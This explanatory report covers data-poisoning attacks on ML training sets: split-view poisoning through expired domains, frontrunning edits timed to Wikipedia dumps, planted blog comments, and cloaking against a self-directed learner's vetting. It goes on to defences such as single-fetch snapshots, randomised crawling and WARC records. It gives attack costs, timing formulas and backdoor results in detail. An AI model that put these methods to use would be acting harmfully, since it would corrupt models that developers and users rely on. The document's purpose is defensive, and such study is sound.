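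Besides buying domains, an attacker could break into a site, pressure its owner, or alter unencrypted traffic on its way to the user. The researchers left these methods out, so their figures cover only attacks that anyone able to buy a domain could carry out.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker in this study has little money and no inside information, but can read the list of URLs that the dataset's maintainer publishes. The attacker can change the content at a small number of those URLs, but cannot add or remove entries or edit the captions. The study assumes that the maintainer and the makers of the download software are honest. It also assumes that users do not check whether their downloads match what the maintainer saw, which they could do with published hashes.

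The attacker does not need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because once they own a domain, every later request to it goes to their server. They can't change the captions, but they can choose among them by picking which domains to buy. For example, someone who wants a model to mistake a picture for an apple can buy domains that once hosted images with "apple" in the caption.

Security researchers knew about the underlying problem long before anyone applied it to training data. *Domain-Z* (Lever, Walls and colleagues, 2016) points out that whoever re-registers an expired domain inherits the trust it earned under its former owner. Attackers had already stolen data or spread malware through the lapsed domains of defunct banks and of sites that supplied JavaScript to other sites. Software that downloads a dataset relies on old domains in much the same way, since it requests whatever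 URLs are in the index.

### How much of each dataset was for sale

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain name in ten datasets from two data centres, once in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups showed that the name did not exist. An expired domain counted as buyable if at least one registrar, a company that sells domain names, offered it for sale in August. They excluded names already held by speculators, since those are slow and expensive to buy. They then ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and calculated how much of each dataset an attacker could control for $1,000.

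In the text of the paper, the share of images for sale ranges from 0.02% to 0.79%. The paper's table has somewhat lower minimum figures, from 0.01% to 0.61%, and also covers three datasets from 2023. Six of the datasets appear below, with figures from that table. The last column multiplies each dataset's size by the share for sale.

| Dataset | Release | Images | On expired domains | For sale for $1,000 (at least) | Number of images for sale |
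| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |

The oldest datasets have the largest share of images on expired domains, because their links have had the most time to lapse. But $1,000 buys far more images in the newer datasets, because they are much bigger. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for language models, the bigger datasets may be easier targets.

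Many attackers would need less than $1,000. Using prices from July 2023, Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of each dataset for less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M that is about 40,000 images, or 680 per dollar. Prices may be this low partly because few other buyers want these names. *Domains Do Change Their Spots* (So, Miramirkhani and colleagues, 2022) argues that some domains with trusting visitors have little value to the professionals who compete for expired names, so an attacker can register them without winning an auction.

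*AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the NSA, the FBI and other security agencies in the US, UK, Australia and New Zealand, calls split-view poisoning a viable threat and repeats the $60 estimate. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of AI security threats, also repeats the estimate. Both took it from the original study, and today's price could be quite different. According to TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe*, buyers re-registered about 65,000 expired domains a day in the first half of 2026, close to a fifth of all new registrations. They may have taken some of the cheap domains, but others will have expired since 2023.

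Since some of the datasets were years old by 2022, many users had probably downloaded them before the domains lapsed. The researchers also tested a new dataset, COYO-700M, on the day it came out, 30 August 2022. They found that 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the images, long enough for some of the first domains to expire before the list was public.

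### Who was still downloading

Changing an image doesn't affect copies people already have, so the attack also depends on new downloads. To count these downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought the three expired domains with the most images in each dataset, along with three others from each chosen at random. They logged all requests to these domains for a year from August 2022.

About 15 million requests arrived each month, many from search crawlers and other visitors unrelated to the datasets. The researchers counted a network address as a downloader only if, within some period, it requested at least 90% of the dataset's URLs on the purchased domains, with at least one from each of the six. At least half of its requests to the researchers' domains in that period also had to be for URLs in that dataset. For Conceptual Captions, only 64 of 2,401 addresses met both conditions, but those 64 made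 28,000 of the 51,000 image requests.

The order of the requests is good evidence that these visitors were downloading datasets. Most of them went through the URLs in the order of the dataset's index. That order is random, so it is hard to see why anyone else would follow it. Also, 77% of the traffic carried an outdated browser name built into img2dataset, a popular download tool.

Over six months, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They would have missed anyone who spread a download over several network addresses, or who wanted only part of a dataset, as is common with the billion-image collections. But a download does not always lead to a trained model, and the logs don't record what people did with the images.

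The researchers' server answered every image request with a 404 error, so nobody received a false image. Carlini and colleagues' slides about the study show the server as a few lines of code, in which one true-or-false setting decides whether visitors get the error or a file called "poison.jpg".

### Training a model on swapped images

Earlier researchers had poisoned models trained on 3 million images, but they assumed the attacker could also rewrite the captions. Carlini and colleagues tested whether the attack would still work on LAION-400M, which is more than 100 times larger, if the attacker couldn't change the captions. They swapped images in their own copy of the dataset and trained a CLIP model on it.

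CLIP learns from pairs of images and captions, and training moves each image's embedding closer to that of its caption. To classify a picture, the model compares it with the text of every possible label and picks the closest. The researchers chose ten target labels from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes of images. For the label "apple", for example, they would take 1,000 entries on buyable domains whose captions contained that word, and replace all the images with a single unrelated picture. The model learned to associate the substituted picture with the target label in six of the ten cases. Buying the domains for all ten labels would have cost at most $1,000 in total.

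The second test was aimed at the filter that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, uses to block unsafe images. The filter compares the embedding of an image with those of a list of unsafe concepts. The researchers took ten harmless pictures and put each one in place of 1,000 images whose captions the LAION-400M index labelled as unsafe. After training, the filter flagged at least nine of the ten harmless pictures. (The paper gives the success rate as "above 90%" in one place and 90% in another.)

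The researchers used 1,000 swapped images for each picture, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M. To save money, they ran the attacks for all 20 pictures in the same training run, so the model saw about 20,000 swapped images, or 0.005% of the dataset. The success rates come from one model and ten pictures per test, so the percentages are imprecise. A developer who removed duplicate images might have discarded most of the copies, though an attacker could make each copy slightly different. Still, the experiment suggests that neither fixed captions nor a very large dataset would be enough to stop the attack.

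The reviewers who accepted the paper for a security conference in 2024 also objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, and so does not reveal a new weakness. Carlini and colleagues agreed that the attack depends on missing checks, but replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked them. Three more datasets without the checks came out after the researchers first posted their paper. The reviewers did describe the results as showing that the attack was practical.

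### Has anybody done it?

Carlini and colleagues also looked for real attacks. They searched for domains whose images had changed since the dataset's release and whose registration records showed a purchase since then. In Conceptual Captions, they checked every domain with more than ten images and found one match. A speculator had bought it and returned an advertisement for every image request. When they compared exact bytes instead of appearance, two more domains matched, but the owners had only let the registration lapse and re-encoded their images. They found no matches in LAION-400M.

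The search could easily have missed an attack. For LAION-400M, the researchers relied on CLIP embeddings, which an attacker can fool. They also relied on only two downloads, so they would not have seen a false image that appeared and disappeared between them. A break-in would not have shown up as a change of ownership. A cloaking server might also have recognised the researchers' network and sent them the original pictures.

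Later work has not found a confirmed case either. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes poisoning of web-scale datasets as "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical", which suggests that nobody has yet seen it in use. The Poison Fountain pages that Zhang and colleagues found in Common Crawl are real poisoned text, but that attack does not depend on anyone having checked the pages first.

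*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) describes a search that doesn't rely on ownership records. The researchers trained CLIP on Conceptual Captions, ranked the images by how far their embeddings were from their neighbours', and checked the most unusual ones by hand. Some were notices that an image was no longer available, still paired with the old captions, which are split views that arose without an attacker. The researchers also found 798 similar pictures of birthday cakes with the same caption, which they treat as an unintentional backdoor. When they added the pattern that the models had learned from the cakes to other images, two models misclassified more than 92% of them. There is no sign that the cake pictures had replaced earlier ones.

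This method might help people find real attacks. In one test, the researchers planted a single picture under many captions containing the word "banana", much as Carlini and colleagues did with their ImageNet labels. The better versions of the method ranked a poisoned image as more unusual than a clean one at least 98% of the time, and 99.96% of the time in the best case. But if that best result held for LAION-400M, people would still have to look through about 160,000 clean images before reaching an average poisoned one.

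Criminals do buy expired domains in bulk, for other reasons. Infoblox's *$7 Million in Expired Domains Fuel a Streaming Empire* (2026) describes a group that uses them for illegal gambling, sports streams and malware. According to TechRadar, the group controls more than 10,000 domains, and 405 of them have been sending commands to malware. Some of these also show live football to human visitors. A group like this could presumably serve poisoned images too, but no one has found such a case. Neither the price of the domains nor the technical difficulty explains why. Attackers may see little profit in poisoning images, or the searches may have been too limited.

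### The same gap in a learner's own pipeline

A learner that crawls for itself does not publish a list of URLs, so an attacker has to guess which ones it will request. Search engines make guessing easier. Antipov (2026), in *Домен умер, но поисковик о нём помнит* ("The domain died, but the search engine remembers it"), reports on 36 addresses whose domains have expired but still turn up in search, which could let an attacker plant commands for AI agents there. Antipov adds that nobody has proved any mass attacks of this kind.

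No published experiment seems to have tested split-view poisoning on a self-directed learner, so applying it to one is an inference. The closest research is on AI agents that carry out tasks. Security engineers use the term "time of check to time of use" for a gap in which something changes after a program checks it and before the program uses it. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 agent tasks in areas such as banking, travel and office work. In 56 of them, one step read information and a later step relied on it being unchanged.

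In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source browser agents and found that such gaps were widespread. On the Forbes home page, for example, an advertisement can appear over the spot an agent has already decided to click. A July 2026 review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists only these two papers on the subject. Both are about agents that act on stale information, rather than models that train on it.

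In a learner, this gap is most obvious when one program checks a page and another downloads it again. Suppose the first program downloads a page, uses a language model to judge whether it looks reliable, and approves the URL. The second program then downloads from that URL and passes the text on for training, although only the first download was checked. An attacker who owns the site can have the server send honest text in response to the first request and false text in response to the next, without waiting for a domain to expire or knowing when the second request will come. If the two programs send different headers, the server can also use those to tell them apart.

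A queue can have the same effect even if the learner's software fetches each page only once. The learner may pick a URL based on a search engine's summary of an older copy, then download the page hours or weeks later. Registrars usually give the previous holder some weeks to renew a lapsed domain, so a stranger is unlikely to acquire one during a short delay, but the site's owner or an intruder can change a page within seconds.

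Approving whole domains leaves a longer gap between the check and the download. Security products often rate a domain by its age, incoming links and visibility in search results, all of which a new owner inherits. Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes of the Past*, note that users generally can't see when a domain changes owners. A learner with a list of trusted sites could therefore accept a page because of a previous owner's reputation.

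The gap is longest when a developer saves storage by keeping only the URLs and downloads the pages again to train the next model. The developer then has a private version of a distributed dataset. Each new training run may include pages that have changed since the learner chose them, and more of the domains will have expired.

The same trick works against an auditor who checks the page after the learner has used it. In the visa fee example, an intruder could have served the correct fee of 60 euros to the vetting program at nine o'clock, served 40 euros to the training download five minutes later, and then restored the page. The vetting program's log and the auditor's visit a year later would both show the correct fee, so neither would reveal the text that misled the learner.

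### Using one fetch for everything

A check covers the training text only if the learner trains on exactly the bytes that the vetting program received. If the two fetch the page separately, whoever controls the server decides whether they receive the same bytes. The developer could compare the two copies and discard any page that differs, but this would also discard many legitimate pages that change between visits. It is simpler to train on the copy that the vetting program received than to fetch the page again.

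The same reasoning applies to the copy that the developer stores for auditors and to the hash that identifies it. If either comes from a separate fetch, it may not match the text the learner read. This leads to a single-fetch rule, under which the developer vets, hashes, stores and trains on the bytes from one fetch.

Operating systems have a similar problem with files. Jiang and colleagues explain that a program may check a file by name and then open a different file under the same name, because someone has changed what the name refers to. The usual remedy is to get hold of the file itself early and use it for every later step, instead of going back to the name. A URL is like the file name, and the stored bytes are like the file.

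Agents that act on web pages cannot follow this rule completely, because they have to click on the live page. Jiang and colleagues' defence checks the page again just before the agent acts, which shortens the gap from seconds to about a tenth of a second. Lilienthal and Hong merged pairs of steps into one and reduced the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. A learner that only reads no longer needs the live page once it has the bytes, so it can remove the gap entirely.

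The crawler should write each response to storage as it arrives, and the other programs should read only from there. A page that relies on scripts may need dozens of requests before its text appears, and the crawler has to store every response. The vetting program should not open the page in its own browser, because that would fetch the page a second time. It should also read the extracted text, because a screenshot may leave out hidden text that the extractor keeps. When the crawler fetches a page again for an update, the new response needs its own snapshot and check.

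The security agencies' advice is consistent with the single-fetch rule, although it does not mention repeated fetches. *AI Data Security* recommends that developers verify and digitally sign a dataset when they ingest it, and store any lasting change to an item as a new entry. It also notes that web crawls have no original curated version to hash. A self-directed learner can use its first stored copy as the reference instead, but that copy only records what arrived, and nobody has confirmed that its content is true. Users of a distributed dataset cannot follow the rule in the same way because they have to download the content after the maintainer has checked it, so they need the maintainer's hashes.

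The rule does not improve the vetting. If a site shows false text only to AI crawlers, the vetting program will receive that text instead of the harmless version, but the program still has to recognise the errors. The language models that Zhang and colleagues tested on Poison Fountain's output were not good at this. Outsiders also cannot tell from the rule alone whether a developer followed it, or whether someone altered the stored copy later. If an attacker has changed the page before the crawler arrives, as in a frontrunning attack, the developer will vet, hash, store and train on the same poisoned bytes.

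## What if the page is already poisoned when it is copied?

A snapshot preserves whatever the server sent, so an attacker can time the attack for when the page is copied. They need to control the page for only a few minutes, and repairing it afterwards doesn't change the copy.

Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning and studied it on Wikipedia. Volunteers there often undo vandalism within minutes, so a vandal who edits an article at a random moment is unlikely to affect a dump of the site. But a vandal who knows when the dump software will reach the article can edit it just beforehand. Even if editors soon restore the live article, the false version stays in the dump and in any dataset that developers build from it.

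Developers rely on the dumps because Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping the live site. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, and a multilingual version of BERT was trained entirely on Wikipedia in 104 languages. Wikipedia's share is much smaller in newer collections such as Dolma 3, where Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067% of the documents.

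### Predicting when the software reaches an article

In 2022, Wikimedia's software copied English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. It sorted the articles by ID number, divided the list into chunks, and worked through the chunks in parallel, each from beginning to end. This took nearly a day, so an attacker who knew only the date could still be many hours off in guessing when a particular article would be copied.

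However, Wikimedia published live statistics that showed when each run began, and the software's speed changed little from one run to the next. If it had reached an article nine hours into the previous run, it would probably do so about nine hours into the next one. For article *i*, with *t*<sub>0</sub> as the start of a run, Carlini and colleagues estimate the copying time as

*t*<sub>i</sub> ≈ *t*<sub>0</sub> + (*t*<sub>i,prev</sub> − *t*<sub>0,prev</sub>)

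The dumps do not list when the software copied each article, but Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit. If a dump contains an article's 10:05 edit but not its 16:30 edit, the software must have copied the article between those times. Because the software worked in order of ID number, edits to neighbouring articles narrow the interval further. The researchers fitted a straight line through these intervals to estimate when each article in the previous dump was copied, with an average error of at most 27 minutes. Most of their predictions for the next dump were within about 30 minutes of the times they later worked out for it.

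### How many malicious edits would reach the dump

An attacker can fail by editing the article after the software has copied it, or so early that someone reverts the edit before the software makes its copy. To find out how long malicious edits last, the researchers collected all edits to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022. They identified reversions by typical phrases in the editors' comments, and assumed that each one undid the previous edit. About 32% of reversions came more than an hour after that edit. The true delays may be longer, since the vandalism was sometimes older than the previous edit.

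The researchers then estimated the share of articles that an attacker could poison with one edit each. In slightly simpler notation than theirs, the estimate is

*A*(*a*) = (1/|*D*|) Σ<sub>i∈D</sub> *b*<sub>i</sub> (1 − *r*<sub>i</sub>)

*D* is the set of articles, and *a* is how far the attacker shifts each edit from the predicted copying time. *b*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the edit comes before the earliest time at which the software could have copied the article, and 0 otherwise. *r*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that someone reverts the edit before the latest possible copying time. *A*(*a*) is therefore the average chance that an edit comes early enough and lasts long enough.

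Suppose the software copied an article at some point between 14:00 and 14:50. An edit made at 13:50 must survive for an hour to be sure of being copied. Since 32% of edits last that long, the article adds 0.32 to the sum. The estimate is conservative because an edit made at 14:10 adds nothing, even if the software actually copied the article at 14:40.

With the best value of *a*, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They considered it unethical to test the attack on the live site, so they made no edits. They say that bans and limits on how fast an account can edit would probably keep a real attacker below 6.5%. They also chose *a* after seeing the results, whereas a real attacker would have to estimate it from earlier dumps. But the figure could be higher, because the estimate allows one attempt per article and an attacker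 could repeat an edit after each reversion. At a 6.5% success rate, about 3,850 edits would put 250 poisoned articles in the dump. That might be enough for a backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues built, which needed 250 documents.

The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and found that 22 of these Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between dumps, so their copying times are easier to predict. Some very small ones, such as Slovenian, had low estimates, but these may not reflect how safe they are. Edits there are so rare that the researchers could not narrow down the copying times, so their conservative counting method gave a low figure. The same limits on real attackers apply in every language.

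### Random order and a day's delay

Carlini and colleagues propose two defences meant to make an attacker keep false text on a page for longer. One is to copy the articles in random order, so that nobody can predict when a given article will be copied. They put the average time reviewers take to detect vandalism on English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. If the software spread its copying evenly over 24 hours, about 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24) would be protected.

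With random order, the remaining 10% is roughly the most that an attacker could expect from one edit per article. The original estimate of 6.5% is lower, but that doesn't mean random order would make matters worse, because 6.5% is a deliberately low figure for an attacker whose timing is imprecise. An attacker who knew the exact minute could do far better, since half of malicious edits last at least five minutes.

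Malicious edits last 2.5 hours on average, but about a tenth last more than a day and could survive an entire 24-hour run, whatever the order of the pages. The calculation assumes that the attacker does not use a series of accounts to put the text back after each reversion.

The other defence is to copy the articles, hold the dump for a while, and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Extending the time for corrections from five minutes to a day would let editors revert 90% of malicious edits instead of 50%. The corrections have to come from trusted people because an attacker could otherwise use the delay to delete accurate text.

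Neither defence works well on articles that few people watch, or in languages with few moderators. An attacker could also make a series of small changes that look reasonable to a human reviewer but affect a model trained on them.

### Wikimedia's dumps in 2026

Wikimedia changed its dumps in 2026, apparently for reasons unrelated to this attack. In January, staff decided to publish files from a new system alongside the old ones and to stop the mid-month dumps, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, the organisation's public task tracker. Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* now directs users to the new files and labels the old text dumps as deprecated. A widely used set of old files, pages-articles, stays on the old system, and staff have no plan to remove it. They mention no change to the order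 in which that system copies pages, so the 2022 method may still work against it.

The new system builds the dumps from its own copy of Wikipedia. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* describes a table with the current text of every page, which the system updates daily. Staff planned to start the main export on the 1st of each month, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps*, so an attacker can still predict the date.

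If the software takes every page from the same daily update, all pages have the same cutoff, and an attacker no longer needs to work out when each page will be copied. But they would have to make all their edits shortly before that cutoff instead of spreading them over a day, so bans and rate limits would hinder them more. No published study seems to have tested this on the new system, and the 2022 percentages can't be assumed to apply to it.

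Wikimedia's public notes on the new system mention neither a random order nor a period for trusted corrections. Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Dumps 2] Reconciliation mechanism to detect and fetch missing/mismatched revisions* describes daily and monthly checks that staff planned for revisions the new system has missed or recorded wrongly. A vandal's edit would pass these checks because it is a genuine revision. The new dumps also come with SHA-256 hashes, which let users check that a file arrived intact, but a file containing a malicious edit would pass that check too.

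### Comments that nobody removes

Frontrunning is necessary only where someone is likely to repair the page. A comment planted on an ordinary blog may stay up for years, so the attacker can wait for a crawler to arrive. Graf and colleagues estimate a 0.13% chance of success per random page, or about 190,000 attempts for 250 documents. They multiply the share of pages with a comment system (3.4%), the share of comments that survive text extraction (71.9%), and the share of the resulting pages that pass all the filters (5.5%). The paper's introduction gives 0.15% instead, which would reduce the number of attempts to about 167,000.

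Most of these attempts would fail because the page has no comment system. An attacker can avoid those pages by first searching Common Crawl's public files for comment forms. Once a comment is on a page, the remaining chance of success is roughly 4%, so about 6,300 posted comments would be enough. Automated software could easily post that many, although many of the forms require an account. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429, or 23%, let visitors post without an account.

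The researchers tested automated commenting on their own copies of WordPress, the most common platform, and posted nothing on real websites. All three methods they tried worked. Real sites may have spam protection that does not show in the stored pages, and moderators may delete some comments. The estimate also assumes that the crawler returns to the page after the attacker has posted. It covers one set of filters, so other developers' filters might let through more or less.

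The planted comments were also far shorter than the gibberish documents behind the figure of 250, averaging only 37.5 words. Gibberish is easier to remove, too. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this on four kinds of poison, gibberish survived in only 1.2% of the documents that contained it, while claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

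Researchers tested the effect of poisoned text by training models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that contained small amounts of it. All the poison favoured one side of a rivalry, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often each model gave the favoured answer a higher probability than the same answer with the names swapped. The model with 1.3 billion parameters did so 52.5% of the time when trained on clean text, 63.7% when poison made up 0.001% of the training tokens, and 71.2% when it made up 0.01%.

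After follow-up training on clean examples, the largest model's figure at the lowest dose fell to 53.6%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model. This kind of attack may therefore have little effect on a finished assistant. A learner that keeps training on new pages after this stage, or that stores their text in memory, might not get the same protection, but the experiments did not cover either case.

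Even the lowest dose was much larger than 250 comments. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so a dose of 0.001% is 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of average length. To place that many at a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would need nearly eight million attempts on random pages, or about 260,000 comments on pages that accept them.

### When someone can predict a learner's visits

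A learner that revisits pages on a schedule makes small dumps of them. If it copies a public wiki every night at 2:00, a vandal can edit the wiki at 1:58. The vandal may learn the time from the developer's documentation, or by making harmless edits and asking the learner about them. No published experiment seems to have tried this attack on a self-directed learner, but it requires only what the Wikipedia attack required.

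Following a site's feed of recent changes could be even riskier. The malicious edit would itself bring the learner to the page, so the attacker would not have to predict when the learner would visit. The learner might arrive within a minute or two, when most bad edits are still up.

Random visiting times would help against both problems, but the learner's copies would be somewhat less fresh. The table below compares three daily schedules for a page on which a malicious edit stays up for 2.5 hours. In the last two rows, the attacker can't predict when the learner will visit. The third column gives the average age of the learner's newest copy at any moment, and the last column gives the age of the newest copy it may use if every copy must wait a day before use.

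| Visits | Chance of copying the edit | Average age of newest copy | Average age with a one-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same time every day, known to the attacker | Close to 100% | 12 hours | 36 hours |
| Random time within each day | About 10% | 14 hours | 38 hours |
| Random gaps that average one day | About 10% | 24 hours | 48 hours |

If the learner visits at a random time each day instead of a fixed one, its newest copy is only two hours older on average. But an attacker who learns that it has not come by 21:30 knows that it will come before midnight. If the gaps between visits follow an exponential distribution, the time since the last visit doesn't help the attacker predict the next one. Some gaps are then much longer than a day, however, and the newest copy is on average twice as old as with a fixed daily time.

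Visiting a page more often keeps the learner's information fresher but also gives it more chances to copy a bad version. A learner that visited every hour would almost certainly copy a bad edit that lasted 2.5 hours, whenever the edit was made. It would soon copy the corrected page too, so the outcome depends on whether it trains on the bad copy before then.

Random timing does nothing against cloaking, a service like Poison Fountain, or a comment that stays up.

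### Waiting before the learner trains

A developer could also store each snapshot immediately but let the learner train on it only after a delay. Suppose a learner copies a Wikipedia article at noon and waits a day. The developer's software then checks the article's public history and finds that a moderator undid the snapshot's latest change at 12:20. The software can discard the snapshot, or fetch the corrected revision and give it its own waiting period and check.

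Most websites have no public history, so the software would have to fetch the page again and compare the two copies. To keep to the single-fetch rule, it should use the second copy only as a warning sign. A paragraph may have disappeared because it was false, but the owner may also have shortened the page, and on an open wiki a vandal may have deleted something true. If nothing has changed, the developer has learned little unless somebody was watching the page. Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about Common Crawl, which has no trusted moderators to catch malicious changes.

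The developer can hold back only part of a page. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of a page from different crawls and treating newly added user comments as riskier. A learner that keeps its snapshots could make this comparison on each return visit, holding back the new comments and using the rest of the page immediately. Graf and colleagues also suggest removing comments before text extraction, which would stop this kind of poison without delay, but the learner would lose useful comments too.

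Delaying the main text does more harm, because the learner usually returns to a page for its new text. If the embassy in the visa example raised its fee from 60 to 70 euros on Monday, a learner with a one-day wait would keep giving the old fee until at least Tuesday. Another day hardly matters for a model that its developers retrain every few weeks, but it could make many answers out of date for an assistant that answers questions about the news from its memory.

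Such an assistant could still use the new page to answer the current question, but keep the text out of its lasting memory until the wait is over. A false page might then spoil one answer without affecting later ones. The developer could also choose a shorter wait for memory than for training, since deleting a memory entry is easier than removing a page's effect from a model's weights. But no length of wait would help with a comment on an abandoned blog, where nobody is left to delete it.

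## How does a WARC file record a page fetch?

WARC, short for Web ARChive, is a file format that libraries and archives use to store web pages, and a developer can use it for a learner's snapshots. A WARC file is a series of records placed end to end. One page fetch normally adds at least two records, one for the request and one for the server's response.

The Internet Archive started in 1996 with a simpler format, ARC, which put a one-line description before each response. Oury's *WARC Implementation Guidelines 1.0* (2009) lists what archives wanted to add, including the headers the crawler sent, free-form metadata, and an identifier for every stored item. The extended format, WARC, became an international standard, ISO 28500, in May 2009. The second edition, ISO's *Information and documentation* (2017), made some small changes, such as allowing fractions of a second in a record's date,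 which helps when a learner fetches the same URL twice in quick succession.

### Eight types of record

Every record begins with a header, which consists of a version line and a list of named fields. After a blank line comes the block, which is the stored content itself. Only four fields are mandatory in every record, according to IIPC's *The WARC Format 1.0*, the text of the first edition from a consortium of national libraries and the Internet Archive. They are a unique ID, a date, the record's type, and the length of the block in bytes. The standard defines eight types:

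| Type | Contents | Possible use for a learner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| warcinfo | Details of the crawl, such as the software and its operator | Showing which version of the crawler was running |
| request | The HTTP request with its headers | Showing the name, language and cookies that the learner sent |
| response | The HTTP response, with status code, headers and body | Keeping the bytes that arrived |
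| resource | A file without the HTTP messages around it | Keeping a screenshot |
| metadata | Notes about another record | Naming the search query or training step |
| revisit | A note that the crawler returned and found the same content | Logging a repeat visit without a second copy |
| conversion | Another version of a stored record's content | Keeping the extracted text |
| continuation | The next part of a record that is too long for one file | Keeping the rest of a very long document |

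A valid WARC file doesn't have to contain any particular type of record, so a developer could truthfully claim to keep WARC files while storing no requests. An auditor then couldn't tell which identity the learner had used. Software that reads WARC files must ignore fields it doesn't recognise, so a developer can add new ones. ISO recommends discussing additions with the IIPC first, in case a suitable field already exists.

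A crawler may write a revisit record because the new content has the same hash as the old, or because the server replied "304 Not Modified". The record normally doesn't contain the page, so it is useful only while the earlier record survives. With a 304 reply, the server sent no new page, so the learner can only have read the earlier copy.

### The embassy page as three records

In the visa fee example, the learner's log contained only a URL and a date. Suppose that the crawler had written WARC records as well, and that the page was very short. The first record would contain the request. (The IDs and hashes in these invented records are shortened.)

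```
WARC/1.1
WARC-Type: request
WARC-Record-ID: <urn:uuid:a1...>
WARC-Date: 2025-10-06T14:05:09Z
WARC-Target-URI: https://embassy.example/visa/fees
WARC-Concurrent-To: <urn:uuid:b2...>
Content-Type: application/http;msgtype=request
Content-Length: 99

GET /visa/fees HTTP/1.1
Host: embassy.example
User-Agent: LearnerBot/2.0
Accept-Language: en
```

The lines above the blank line are the record's header, and the lines below it are the message the learner sent to the server. The message included the learner's name and a preference for English, but no cookies. The target URI is the address the learner requested. The concurrent-to field contains the ID of the response record from the same fetch. This link applies in both directions, so the response record doesn't need to repeat it.

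```
WARC/1.1
WARC-Type: response
WARC-Record-ID: <urn:uuid:b2...>
WARC-Date: 2025-10-06T14:05:09Z
WARC-Target-URI: https://embassy.example/visa/fees
WARC-IP-Address: 203.0.113.7
WARC-Block-Digest: sha256:51c0...
WARC-Payload-Digest: sha256:e98a...
Content-Type: application/http;msgtype=response
Content-Length: 169

HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Date: Mon, 06 Oct 2025 14:05:09 GMT
Content-Type: text/html

<html><body><nav>Home | Visas | Contact</nav><p>A visa costs 40 euros.</p></body></html>
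```

The page gave the fee as 40 euros, so an auditor who trusts the record can rule out a misreading. The WARC date is when the fetch began by the crawler's clock, and it matches the date in the request record because both records belong to the same fetch. The date further down comes from the server's clock. In the IIPC's sample record, the two clocks differ by 104 seconds. The IP address is the numeric address of the machine the crawler contacted. If it differs from the address on an earlier visit, the site may have changed hands, although sites also move for ordinary reasons.

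A digest is a content hash, a short value that the crawler computes from exact bytes. The block digest covers all 169 bytes of the block, including the server's headers, while the payload digest covers only the 88 bytes of the page. If the learner fetched the same page again ten seconds later, the new date in the headers would change the block digest but not the payload digest. An auditor would therefore use the payload digest to check whether two visits returned the same page, and the block digest to check whether a stored response is intact.

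Both digests are optional, and the standard recommends no particular hash function. Many servers compress a page before sending it, in which case the standard defines the payload as the compressed version. Two responses with identical HTML can therefore have different payload digests if the server compressed them differently.

The third record contains the text that the learner's software extracted:

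```
WARC/1.1
WARC-Type: conversion
WARC-Record-ID: <urn:uuid:c3...>
WARC-Date: 2025-10-06T14:05:12Z
WARC-Target-URI: https://embassy.example/visa/fees
WARC-Refers-To: <urn:uuid:b2...>
WARC-Block-Digest: sha256:0fd7...
Content-Type: text/plain
Content-Length: 22

A visa costs 40 euros.
```

The refers-to field links the extracted text to the response it came from. The text omits the menu, and its date is three seconds later because it marks when the extraction began. A conversion record's payload is the whole block, so one digest is enough.

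Archivists designed conversion records mainly for moving old files into newer formats, and the standard has no field for the software that did the conversion. The IIPC's public issue list includes a March 2019 proposal to add one. Until the standard has that field, the developer can name the extractor and its version in a metadata record that refers to the conversion record. Metadata records can be stored in a different file from the records they describe and written much later, so if the learner trains on the text three days later, the developer can record the training step in a new one without changing the original file.

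### Finding one record among billions

The IIPC recommends a size of about 1 GB for each WARC file, and Common Crawl's files are close to that. Its August 2026 crawl contains 2.14 billion pages in 100,000 WARC files, which total 84.78 tebibytes (about 93 terabytes) compressed, according to *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026). An average file is therefore about 0.93 GB and contains some 21,000 pages.

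If the crawler compressed each file as a whole, a reader would have to unpack everything before the page they wanted. The standard recommends compressing each record separately and joining the compressed pieces. A separate index then lists where each piece begins. The index entry for the embassy's page might contain this information:

| URL | Date | File | Start | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
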